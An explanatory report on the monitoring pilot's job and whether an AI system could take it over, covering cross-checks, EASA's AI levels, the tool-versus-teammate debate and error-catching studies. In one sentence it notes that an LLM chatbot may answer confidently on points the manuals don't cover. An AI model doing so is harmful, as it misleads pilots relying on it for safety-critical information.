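# AI as a crew member in the cockpit: monitoring, cross-checking and procedures under a pilot's supervision

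## What does the second pilot do?

An airliner has two pilots, one of whom controls the aircraft's path at any given moment, by hand or through the autopilot. The other monitors the aircraft, its systems and the flying pilot, speaks up when something is wrong, and handles the radio and the checklists. Developers are now building artificial-intelligence (AI) systems that could take over part of the monitoring pilot's job. Some would only inform or recommend, while others would have ongoing duties as part of the crew. Whether either kind could do the job safely depends on what it involves, and few jobs are described more fully in writing.

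Two pilots are a small crew by historical standards. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues led from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the early airline captains as solo performers whose crews grew once large aircraft became too complex for one person to operate. By the 1940s a long-range airliner commonly carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer to manage the engines and fuel, a navigator to work out the position, and a radio operator to exchange messages with the ground. The specialists then left one by one. Better voice radio let the pilots talk to controllers themselves, so they no longer needed a radio operator. Computers replaced the navigator and, together with more reliable machinery, the flight engineer. By the 1980s manufacturers were designing large airliners for two pilots.

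The removal of the three specialists is a weaker precedent for removing the second pilot than it looks. The specialists mostly ran equipment, and better equipment could do that directly, but the second pilot is there in large part to check another person. According to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, checking the flying pilot's actions is one of the most important single reasons for having a two-pilot crew.

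### Roles and ranks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the two pilots' roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), also known as advisory circular 120-71B, which is non-binding guidance for airlines. The pilot flying controls the path of the aircraft at a given time, in flight or on the ground. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any actual or potential deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. The roles stay the same when the autopilot is on, and the pilot flying should still hand over control before taking on any task that would distract from flying.

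In *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), the previous edition of the circular, the FAA renamed the second role from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring" because it thought it made more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing. Accident data and studies of crews had both indicated that monitoring by the non-flying pilot was important.

Captain and first officer (or co-pilot) are ranks, separate from the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. The captain normally sits on the left and, as pilot in command, is responsible for the safety of the flight whichever pilot is flying. Before each flight, the captain decides who will be pilot flying, and the two normally take turns over a day's work. When the first officer flies, the captain becomes the pilot monitoring and works the radios, according to *Flight-deck roles*, an article from the Aircraft Owners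 and Pilots Association (AOPA). At some airlines, the pilots also swap roles within a flight. One flies the approach on instruments while the other monitors, and the monitoring pilot then takes over for the landing. The FAA's *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, a one-page safety alert from 2015, recommends that pilots make every such handover aloud, with one assigning the role, the other accepting it, and a short briefing on the state of the aircraft.

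The "second pilot" is whoever is monitoring at the time, and may be the more senior of the two. Both pilots must be able to fly and to monitor. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) makes the entire crew responsible for the aircraft's path. One pilot at a time controls it, and the other must know where the aircraft should be going and be fully capable of flying it there by hand. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, similarly says that both roles include monitoring tasks. Rank still matters, though. A research report summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation lists the relative status of captain and first officer, along with each pilot's workload and expertise, among the factors behind the effect of role assignment on performance.

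### Procedures, callouts and challenges

Standard operating procedures are the airline's written rules on who does what, when, and in which words. The FAA expects airlines to test them and crews to apply them uniformly, in normal flight and in emergencies. They let two pilots fly an airliner together an hour after meeting for the first time. They also give the pilot monitoring an agreed speed, flap setting and sequence of actions to compare the flight with, so that identifying a deviation isn't a matter of opinion.

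The FAA lists what an effective monitor does instead of defining monitoring in one line. The monitoring pilot keeps comparing the aircraft's attitude and engine power with the resulting flight path, and tells the pilot flying when the autopilot isn't doing what the crew wants. The monitoring pilot should also consider that the displays themselves might be wrong, and look for other evidence that confirms or contradicts them.

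In a cross-check, which is narrower than monitoring, a second agent uses its own source to verify one action, value or decision. For example, when one pilot programs the flight computer before departure, the other should confirm the entries independently. *Cross-Checking Process*, another SKYbrary article, gives the example of take-off performance, where the second pilot closely monitors, checks or repeats the first pilot's calculation. Repeating the calculation from the original figures is a stronger check than watching, since a watcher may accept a wrong starting weight and the results that follow from it.

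A callout is a spoken report of a state or a deviation. In an example from the 2017 circular, the pilot monitoring says "1-dot high" when the display shows the aircraft slightly above its glide path, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns the aircraft to the path. A challenge is a spoken objection that requires an answer, and a callout can also serve as a challenge. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the FAA suggests that the pilot monitoring should, if safety requires it, announce "I have control, going around", take over and break off the landing. The airline's procedures should specify how large a deviation requires a callout, what words to use, and when the pilot monitoring should take over.

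In checklists, "challenge" has a milder sense. A crew normally sets up the aircraft from memory, in a practised sequence called a flow, and then uses the checklist to confirm the most important items. One pilot reads out an item (the challenge), and the other verifies it and responds. The FAA prefers a response that states the actual switch position or setting. "Set" and "checked" are poor answers because a pilot can give them without looking.

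Crew resource management is the trained practice of communicating, sharing work and questioning one another in a crew. The FAA defines it more broadly as the effective use of all available resources, including people, hardware and information, for safe and efficient flight. The training grew out of accidents in the 1970s in which crews of flyable aircraft lost track of something basic. Shively and colleagues cite United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel, and Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, whose crew was distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. Both crews had a flight engineer as well as two pilots, so the problem was not a shortage of people. A simulator study by Ruffell Smith then suggested that the captain's style of leadership and communication correlated with the whole crew's performance. In the 1980s, industry and government used such findings to develop a new kind of team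 training.

Crew resource management now assumes that every pilot will make mistakes and that the crew's task is to catch them before they matter. One of its tools is called "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot states an intended action, the other pilot confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. One person remains in charge throughout, but information has to travel both up and down, so a junior pilot who knows something important keeps trying until the captain has understood it.

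### Cleared to 8,000 feet, set to 6,000

Suppose an airliner is descending through 12,000 feet on autopilot, and the controller clears it down to 8,000. The pilots use a knob to set the altitude at which the autopilot will level off, and a small window on the panel in front of them shows that altitude. The pilot flying sets 6,000, perhaps after mishearing the controller or turning the knob too far. The aircraft is now heading for an altitude 2,000 feet below its clearance, where there may be another aircraft or high ground.

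The second pilot first guards against error by listening. Both pilots normally follow the radio, so the pilot monitoring now has a separate memory of the number 8,000. Before anyone sets the altitude, there is little to compare that number with except what the pilot expects from the arrival route on the chart, the minimum safe altitude for the area and the clearances that controllers usually give there. Later checks use the remembered number as their reference, so a pilot who was away from the radio needs a briefing on any instructions that came in the meantime.

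Next the pilot monitoring reads the clearance back to the controller, "descending eight thousand feet". The controller can check the readback against the clearance as given, and the pilot flying can check it against the clearance as heard. A pilot flying who heard "six" should notice the difference. Under the FAA's 2003 circular, pilots should ask the controller at once to clear up any confusion. If the pilot flying heard "eight" but is about to turn the knob too far, the readback will still sound right to everyone.

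The check of the selected value is meant to catch that slip. The 2003 circular gives an example with the autopilot on. The pilot flying makes the setting, points to it, and states the assigned altitude. The pilot monitoring then points to the same window and says aloud what he or she understands the clearance to be. Here the window shows 6,000 and the pilot monitoring says "eight thousand", so the crew can spot the error within seconds, while the aircraft is still far above both altitudes. The check works only if the monitoring pilot's number comes from the clearance, because reading "six thousand" off the window would not reveal the error.

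When the pilot flying is steering by hand, the pilot monitoring makes the setting instead, and the pilot flying confirms it. In an aircraft without an altitude alerter, both pilots write down the clearance, confirm that their figures match, and cross off the old clearance.

If the wrong setting goes unnoticed, one more planned check remains. The FAA's template for airline procedures includes monitoring during the last 1,000 feet of any altitude change, typically with the callout "one thousand to go". A monitoring pilot who is counting down to the clearance will make the call at 9,000 feet and has good reason to look at the window again. At a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, that leaves 40 seconds before the aircraft goes below its cleared altitude. But a pilot who is counting down to the number in the window will make the same call at 7,000 feet, when the aircraft is already 1,000 feet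 too low. An automatic alert based on the selected altitude has the same weakness. The monitoring pilot has to compare the altimeter reading with the clearance as they remember it or wrote it down.

Beyond that point the pilot monitoring can only report a deviation that has already happened, and the controller may well notice it first. Some controllers can see the mistake earlier, because the aircraft's transponder can send the selected altitude to the ground. *Cross-Checking Process* lists this among the tools that help controllers monitor pilots, but cautions that such tools do not replace the existing procedures. The article also summarises a case from 4 December 2023, when the crew of a Boeing 737 abandoned an approach to London Stansted without setting the 3,000-foot altitude at which they were due to level off. They climbed 1,000 feet past it before reacting to an alert from the controller.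 They then descended back through 3,000 feet at almost 9,000 feet per minute, and the ground-proximity system sounded "pull up" just as they were starting to recover, 1,740 feet above the ground.

If both pilots in the example mishear the clearance as 6,000, these checks may not catch the error. The pilot monitoring reads back "six thousand", and if the controller misses it, the check of the selected value will pass because the 6,000 in the window matches what both pilots remember. The callout on approaching the altitude will pass for the same reason. The crew can carry out each check exactly as written and still descend through 8,000 feet. Even with a correct reference available, human crews sometimes skip these checks or look without noticing an error.

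### The second pilot's other functions

Catching errors is only part of the job, and the rest of it calls for different abilities.

The second pilot takes on work so that the pilot flying can concentrate on the aircraft's path. In an example from the FAA's 2003 circular, a crew breaks off a landing. The pilot flying calls for each change and flies the climb. The pilot monitoring moves the flap lever, checks the engine power, announces that the aircraft is climbing, raises the landing gear on command and informs the controller. Crews can also redistribute tasks when something fails. In a case Shively and colleagues describe, the captain gives the first officer the flying and the radio, which frees the captain to run a checklist and work on a change of destination.

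Sharing work makes checking harder, because a pilot who is busy with one task monitors everything else less well. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement whenever the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement distracted one pilot just when a new altitude clearance was likely, and the airline dropped the rule. For the same reason, the FAA recommends that only one pilot at a time have their head down while the aircraft is moving.

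The second pilot also helps the captain make decisions, such as whether to divert around a storm or accept a shorter runway. Unlike the setting in the altitude example, these decisions can't be checked against a right answer known in advance. The second pilot contributes information the captain may lack, a view of the risks, and sometimes an objection, and the captain then decides. The pilots can discuss some of this when they are less busy, in briefings before departure and before the approach.

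The second pilot also has to be able to fly and land the aircraft alone if the other pilot collapses, which is a far larger task than noticing the collapse. Noticing can be hard too, because incapacitation may be partial or gradual, and a pilot who has stopped taking things in may still be sitting upright with a hand on the controls. The FAA lists both "subtle incapacitation" and failure to respond to two challenges as grounds for taking control. An unanswered challenge is therefore also a sign that something may be wrong with the pilot.

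Finally, the two pilots help each other stay alert. People find it difficult to watch continuously for rare errors, and the FAA links lapses in quiet periods to boredom and complacency. Pilots often don't notice that their own monitoring has slipped. A colleague is more likely to notice, and airlines teach crews to watch each other's workload and mental state and to offer help when a partner is overloaded. Asking about the next turn can refocus a colleague whose attention has drifted. When a pilot returns from a rest break, the pilot flying gives them a formal briefing on the state of the aircraft and its systems and on the current instructions from air traffic control.

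## When is an AI system a crew member rather than an adviser?

Airliners already carry machines that fly the aircraft, watch for danger and calculate performance, but nobody counts them as crew, so an AI system would need more than these functions to count as crew. An AI adviser informs or recommends and leaves every action to the pilot, while an AI crew member has standing duties, speaks up unprompted, and may carry out assigned actions under a pilot's supervision. A crew member must also share the crew's understanding of the plan and be able to report that it has reached its limits, because no human could do the second pilot's job without these abilities.

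### Five features

A standing duty is a job the system is responsible for on every flight, whether or not anyone asks. One way to recognise such a duty is to consider what the system's silence would mean. When a chatbot produces nothing, the pilots know they have lost some help. But if the airline's procedures give a system the job of checking the selected altitude, its silence could mean that the altitude is right or that the system never made the check, and a pilot who no longer makes the check can't tell which.

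In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that the effort of proving an AI system safe should grow with the risk and with how far people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification.

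An AI system with a duty to monitor has to speak up unprompted, because a pilot who already suspects an error hardly needs the callout. Timing is difficult, since a system that reported every small deviation might distract the pilots at a busy moment, as the passenger announcement at 10,000 feet did. A crew member also has to follow up. An adviser's work is finished once its message is on the screen, but a monitoring pilot who gets no answer to a challenge repeats it and may then take control.

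In Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024 as guidance for developers, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval. By that definition, a machine that lowers the landing gear on command is acting but has no authority. It would have some if it chose when to lower the gear.

For the altitude check, sharing the plan means that the system has the controller's instruction, "eight thousand", as well as the number in the window. Other duties require more information, such as which runway the crew expects and what they intend to do if the weather gets worse. EASA uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for pilot and system, but only for ease of reading, since an AI system has only a representation of the situation. A correct and current representation may be enough for a cross-check, but it may still differ from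 what the pilot believes, and neither will detect the difference unless they communicate.

The last feature is that the system reports its own limits. EASA asks developers to define an operational domain, the conditions (such as weather and geography) in which the system is meant to work. A system can compare the current conditions with that definition and report when they fall outside it. An error inside the domain is harder to report because the system may have no sign that anything is wrong. Some machine-learning systems may be able to estimate how uncertain their outputs are, which would help if the estimates were reliable.

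### Four machines compared

An ordinary autopilot has a continuing task from the moment a pilot engages it, and it moves the controls continuously, but it has no access to the plan behind its target. If the air traffic controller has cleared the aircraft to 8,000 feet and the pilot has set 6,000, the autopilot will level off at 6,000, because it can't check the setting against the clearance and flag the mismatch. When it meets conditions it can't handle, it typically disconnects and sounds an alarm, and the pilots may have had little notice that the limit was close.

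Warning systems are closer to crew members in one respect, because they operate throughout the flight and alert the pilots without being asked. Some of their alerts are also more binding than advice. When the collision-avoidance system instructs pilots to climb or descend, international procedures require them to comply even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. A system can therefore direct the pilots without being able to operate the controls itself. But each warning system checks for only one kind of hazard. If the aircraft descended through its cleared altitude over flat ground with no other traffic nearby, neither the terrain warning nor the collision warning would sound.

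A chatbot with access to the manuals is an adviser, however fluent its answers, because it responds only when a pilot asks. Without data from the aircraft, it can't detect that the pilot is asking about the wrong failure. If it runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, it may also give a confident answer on a point the manuals don't cover. Connecting it to the aircraft's data would make it a better adviser, but it would start to become a crew member when the airline's procedures assigned it something to monitor.

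A system that runs checklists and sets switches is harder to classify, because its role depends largely on how the airline uses it. If the pilot calls for the landing checklist and the system works through the items and reports the result, it resembles an autopilot, carrying out a task on command. Moving the switches contributes least to making it a crew member. To take over the monitoring pilot's part, the system would also have to detect that nobody had called for the checklist, compare each setting with the runway and weight the crew had planned for, hold back any item that no longer applied, and report any item it couldn't verify.

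### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they decide and do. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the levels are guidance and not yet law, although the agency is moving toward requirements for particular domains of aviation. The levels apply only to systems that learn from data or reason from a knowledge base, so a conventional autopilot has no level.

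| Level | What the system does | Who decides | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No link to a decision | No direct contact with the system |
| 1A, augmentation | Adds to or organises what the human perceives | Human | Keeps full authority |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the human choose between options | Human | Keeps full authority |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically | Human, or the system under the human's direction | Cross-check every decision and intervene in every action |
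| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them | Human and system share decisions | Intervene in every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions | System | Override selected decisions after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions | System | Nothing, as no human takes part |

EASA (2026) released the newest version of the scale for comment in June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. Issue 02 had three levels but gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the new text adds Level 0 for systems that have no direct contact with a user. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 and describes two substitutes for close human supervision at that level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system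 sends an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system monitors the AI in place of a person.

When EASA (2024) announced Issue 02, it used "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, but the draft, as *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes it, uses the phrase only for Level 2B. The distinction between 2A and 2B appears to be the same in both versions.

In cooperation (2A), the system helps the pilot achieve their own goal. A fixed plan sets the system's tasks for each situation, and the system gives the pilot feedback on its decisions and actions. The pilot and the system don't need a shared awareness of the situation, and EASA doesn't consider communication a central ability at this level. Its examples include an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for the approach, and a system that decides at the last permitted height whether to continue an automatic landing,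 provided the pilot can still break off the landing.

In collaboration (2B), the pilot and system work toward a shared goal and can redistribute tasks during the flight. EASA describes a descent in which the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. Another EASA example is a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which would discuss changes of strategy with the pilot in ordinary language.

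The pilot sets the goal at Level 2A. At Level 2B, the developers define the shared goals in advance, when they describe how crews will use the system. The levels differ mainly in who makes decisions. A pilot working with a 2A system can check every decision it makes, whereas a 2B system makes some decisions with relative independence. At both levels, the pilot must be able to override the system and remains accountable for the flight.

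The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA puts a system that automatically carries out the pilot's decision at Level 2A, but elsewhere it allows some automatic action at Level 1, so a checklist system that sets switches only on command might fit either level. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt, and to classify a system by the most it can do, even if it does less for most of the flight.

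EASA's scale also leaves out how far the crew depends on the system to speak up, which matters a good deal in a cockpit. An AI that listened to every clearance, checked every altitude setting and challenged the pilot about errors would have much of the monitoring pilot's job, even if it couldn't move any switches. Yet it would probably count as Level 1, because the pilot would still make every decision. A system can therefore rank low on this scale and still be more than an adviser.

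EASA allows a task to belong to the pilot or to the system, but never to both. For cross-checking, selecting an altitude and verifying it must therefore be separate tasks with separate owners. If a developer listed only "manage the selected altitude" and assigned it to the system, the design would include no second check.

A second pilot must be able to take over if the first one collapses. Level 2 assumes a human who can oversee and override the system, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. A virtual co-pilot that could fly and land the aircraft after its only pilot had collapsed would therefore seem to need Level 3 authority for that part of the flight. Since developers must classify a system by its highest capability, the whole system would then belong at Level 3. EASA's 2B example fits a virtual co-pilot that shares the work of a healthy pilot better than one that fully replaces a second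 pilot.

### The case for a machine teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) draws on research into how people coordinate to set out what a machine would need to take part. The machine must enter a basic agreement to work together, which includes repairing misunderstandings. It needs a model of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty. Its partners must be able to predict and direct it. It should make its own status and intentions obvious and interpret the signals others give about theirs.

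The remaining requirements are about changing plans under pressure. A team player can negotiate goals when circumstances change, and its planning software lets people and machines revise a plan together. It also helps manage attention by getting important messages through to a busy partner and holding trivial ones until later. Finally, everyone in the team has to keep the effort of coordinating low. A cockpit system that needed a long typed explanation before accepting a new runway would fail this last requirement, even if its eventual answer was excellent.

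Klein and colleagues didn't expect machines to meet all ten requirements soon. They thought that no automation then in sight could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other, and that the best to come might be like having a small child or a novice as a partner. LLMs have since made conversation with machines much easier, but fluent conversation meets only some of the requirements. A system may discuss a diversion well without detecting that the pilot has stopped listening. The requirements are also a theoretical proposal, and Klein and colleagues didn't test whether a cockpit that met them would be safer.

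The NASA-led paper by Shively and colleagues proposes crew resource management as the model for working with machines too. It recommends communication in both directions, so that the automation can give reasons and the pilot can question them or supply missing information. It also recommends working agreements that set out beforehand what the people and the automation will each do and under which conditions, as standard operating procedures already do for human crews.

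Crew resource management works partly because first officers have a reason to speak up, since they share the danger and could lose their licences. The analogy with a first officer is weaker here because an AI system has neither of these incentives. It also has no need to fear annoying the captain, but its developers still have to build in the persistence that training tries to draw out of a junior pilot.

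Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, treats work divided between a person and a machine as teamwork, whether or not the machine resembles a colleague. The parts of the job remain interdependent, and somebody has to do the extra work of coordinating them. In *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) propose ways to measure how well a given division works. One problem they look for is a mismatch between authority and responsibility. If a machine performs a function while the pilot remains responsible for the result, the pilot has the new task of monitoring the machine.

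EASA's Level 2B is designed so that the system makes some of the decisions and the pilot answers for them. This mismatch needn't rule out such a system, since captains already answer for decisions that first officers make while flying. But any estimate of how much work a 2B system saves should subtract the work of supervising it.

### The case against

In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against designing AI systems as "teammates". He says the metaphor leads developers to imitate people and neglect what computers do better, such as drawing on large databases, sensing more acutely than people, and displaying a lot of information at once. It may also encourage users to trust a machine too much and make it unclear who is responsible when it fails. He prefers to think of AI systems as powerful tools that people control, and he thinks such tools can be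 highly automated while still giving people a high degree of control.

His argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of the wrong altitude setting. A human monitor has to remember "eight thousand" and say it aloud because people can't display their memories. A machine could continuously show the clearance it picked up beside the altitude the pilot selected, and highlight any difference. A synthetic first officer that spoke the number at the right moment might be a worse use of the same technology.

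A separate objection concerns the "substitution myth". Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players*, use the term for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make the same criticism of lists that sort tasks by whether people or machines do them better. They argue that using a machine's strength to remove a human weakness also changes what people do and creates new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody foresaw.

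Earl Wiener studied crews on the first highly computerised airliners in the 1980s. He found that the new flight computers tended to save work in cruise, when pilots had little to do, and add programming near the airport, when they were already busy, a pattern he called "clumsy automation".

An AI that took over the altitude check could have similar side effects. A monitoring pilot who no longer has to compare the clearance with the altitude window may listen less carefully, and will then remember the clearance less well at the "one thousand to go" call. The pilot flying may also stop pointing at the window and stating the altitude, because no human will respond. The crew would also have to judge whether the AI got the radioed clearance right. The AI might still make the flight safer overall, but its accuracy at the altitude check alone wouldn't show whether it did.

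In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2024) examine the term "co-pilot", which software companies have borrowed from aviation. They favour the metaphor, provided the human is the pilot, with ultimate control and responsibility, and the AI has a well-defined supporting role. They also draw warnings from aviation, where heavy reliance on automation can reduce pilots' vigilance and erode their skills. The metaphor therefore holds only if the person stays actively engaged.

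An airliner's co-pilot does much more than support the captain, since a first officer can fly the aircraft and take over. In software, the word still means a subordinate, but one without most of that competence. Calling a writing assistant a co-pilot does little harm, but using the name for a cockpit system could lead people to assume that somebody is there to take over.

### Where the two sides part

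Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. Woods co-wrote both the ten requirements and the criticism of the substitution myth, and the two are consistent, because if a machine changes everyone's work, its designers have to plan for coordination. Most of the ten requirements would also suit one of Shneiderman's tools, since he too wants people to be able to understand, predict and control what a machine does. Nobody on either side proposes to hold the machine responsible for an accident. Even EASA's "collaboration" falls short of what Klein and colleagues ask for, because developers define the system's goals in advance, while Klein and colleagues expect a team player to be able to negotiate them.

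In practice, the disagreement is about what the system should do when it and the pilot differ. Suppose the system has heard 8,000 and the pilot has selected 6,000. A designer who follows Shneiderman would make the discrepancy very hard to miss and let the pilot decide what to do. A designer who follows crew resource management would have the system challenge the pilot aloud, wait for an answer, and challenge again if none came. A system with Level 2B authority might correct the setting itself and tell the pilot, who could reverse the change.

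Each of these designs can fail in a different way. The pilot may not look at the display, or may grow used to false spoken challenges. The third design may replace a correct altitude with a wrong one because the system misheard the controller. The choice between them depends on how often the system is right, how often pilots miss errors without it, and how well they catch its mistakes, and none of these can be determined by calling the system a tool or a teammate.

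## How well do two human pilots catch each other's errors?

An AI crew member would have to do at least as well as the pilot whose work it took over, so human performance is the baseline. The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) counted how often airline crews deviated from written procedures on ordinary flights and how often anyone corrected the deviation.

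### Sixty ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat between 2005 and 2008. Only two of the flights were at the third airline. He recorded every departure from procedure he saw, including trivial ones and ones that circumstances may have justified, so the study mostly calls them deviations rather than errors.

He recorded 899 deviations, between 1 and 38 per flight, with an average of 15. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and 314 involved what the study calls primary procedures, such as controlling the aircraft, setting up its systems, communicating and planning. Crews had many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of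 their opportunities.

Somebody corrected 161 of the deviations, or 18%. The other pilot made 63% of those corrections and the pilot who had deviated made 17%. Air traffic controllers made most of the rest, and Berman made 11. The pilots therefore corrected only about 11% of each other's deviations, but the rate varied widely with the type of deviation, as these examples from the study show.

| Deviation | Number seen | Number corrected |
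|---|---|---|
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Error in dealing with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Error in using the flight computer | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Checklist item omitted, incomplete or incorrect | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Poor planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 (5%) |
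| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 (1%) |

A wrongly selected altitude, like the 6,000 feet in the earlier example, belongs in the top row, where the correction rate was high, though based on only 18 cases. People hardly ever corrected a missed check. Once the moment for a callout has passed, there is often nothing left to correct, and a pilot who points out every omission may make the cockpit tense for little benefit.

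About 140 of the 211 late or missing callouts were "one thousand to go". Crews missed that call roughly a third of the time, and often made it only after the aircraft's altitude chime had prompted them, so the late call added no independent check.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, but 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed. The approaches were the most troubling. Airlines require crews to have the speed, path, engine power and flaps settled by a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, and to break off the landing if they don't. Eleven of the 60 approaches failed the airline's criteria at some point, and in eight of those 11 the crew continued past the final limit and landed. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one became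 stable only at 200 feet and landed long. No monitoring pilot called out what was wrong and by how much ("twenty knots fast", for example), although the airlines' procedures didn't specifically require it.

Other researchers have found higher catch rates. Dismukes and Berman cite 36% in an earlier set of observed airline flights and 63% in a simulator study. The observers on the earlier flights recorded fewer than two errors per flight, so they probably ignored many small deviations of the kind that Berman recorded and crews let pass.

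Berman's count is also uncertain. Only one observer could travel on each flight, so nobody could check his judgement. He inferred where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. Airlines had collected much similar data by 2010, but researchers had published few quantitative studies of it, so the human baseline rests on a small and ageing sample.

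### Thirty-seven accidents

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

Investigators identified 302 errors in these 37 accidents. Seventy were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the Board considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident. In 19 accidents, a monitoring failure followed the last causal error, and catching that error was often the crew's final chance to prevent the accident.

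Poor tactical decisions made up 22% of the errors that a colleague might have challenged, but 40% of those that the NTSB recorded as unchallenged. Most of these unchallenged decisions were failures to act, and the most common tactical error was continuing an unstable approach. In one accident, the captain didn't relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer didn't voice his concern soon enough.

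This kind of error is hard to cross-check because nobody moves a switch or enters a number that the monitoring pilot could verify. The monitoring pilot has to recognise that the captain should have changed the plan by now.

### What accident counts leave out

Accident files leave out the errors that somebody caught, so the figure of 84% doesn't mean that monitoring fails 84% of the time. Suppose that every dangerous error the second pilot misses causes a crash. Investigators would then find a monitoring failure in every crash, whether second pilots caught 99% of dangerous errors or only half. They therefore can't use accident files to tell good monitoring from bad.

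The figures also depend on which accidents are included. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, covers 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995, whatever their cause. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not used crew resource management correctly. This share, roughly a tenth of all the accidents, is much smaller than the NTSB's 84%, although the two reviews also measured different failures.

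Successful catches leave few records. If the monitoring pilot says "eight thousand" and the pilot flying turns the altitude knob back, the flight continues and there may be nothing to report. Dismukes and Berman recorded several catches that would not have appeared in accident files. One captain turned on the engine anti-icing before entering cloud but forgot the ignition, and the first officer noticed and switched it on. On another flight, the first officer heard a ground controller direct another aircraft head-on towards theirs and objected at once over the radio.

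In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) argue that investigations which work backwards from an accident tend to fault the pilots, who are often the last line of defence, and overlook what pilots get right on other days. To correct this imbalance, they reviewed 92 publications and then analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome.

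The best known of the 14 is United Airlines Flight 232. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in cruise and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. After simulator trials, the NTSB concluded that pilots could not have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway. A United check pilot travelling as a passenger also helped the crew, so more people were working on the problem than in a normal two-pilot cockpit.

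Two other cases show more clearly the benefit of having two pilots, or two sets of instruments. After an explosive decompression on Aloha Airlines Flight 243, the noise was so loud that the pilots communicated by hand signals. They found that the aircraft became harder to control at low speed and with more flap, so they kept to 170 knots for the landing. On Qantas Flight 72, false sensor data twice caused the flight-control computers to pitch the aircraft down. The captain worked out that his main display was unreliable and flew by the first officer's.

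Sarter and colleagues chose these accidents because the crews had done well, so the cases show what crews can achieve but not how often. Most also involve the whole crew, which makes it hard to isolate the second pilot's contribution. The study does compare five cases in which both engines failed, and the crews' actions partly explain why the outcomes differed so much.

In the eye-tracking research that the study reviews, the pilot flying looks mostly outside during take-off, while the monitoring pilot attends more to airspeed and the engine and systems display. The two also divide the instruments between them when they break off a landing. On approach, both look mainly out of the window and at the primary flight display, though the monitoring pilot's attention is spread more widely. This gives them two chances to notice a problem there, but both may miss one elsewhere. Of the NTSB's 37 accidents,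 19 happened during approach or landing. Sarter and colleagues conclude that a second pilot seems necessary for safety but may not be sufficient.

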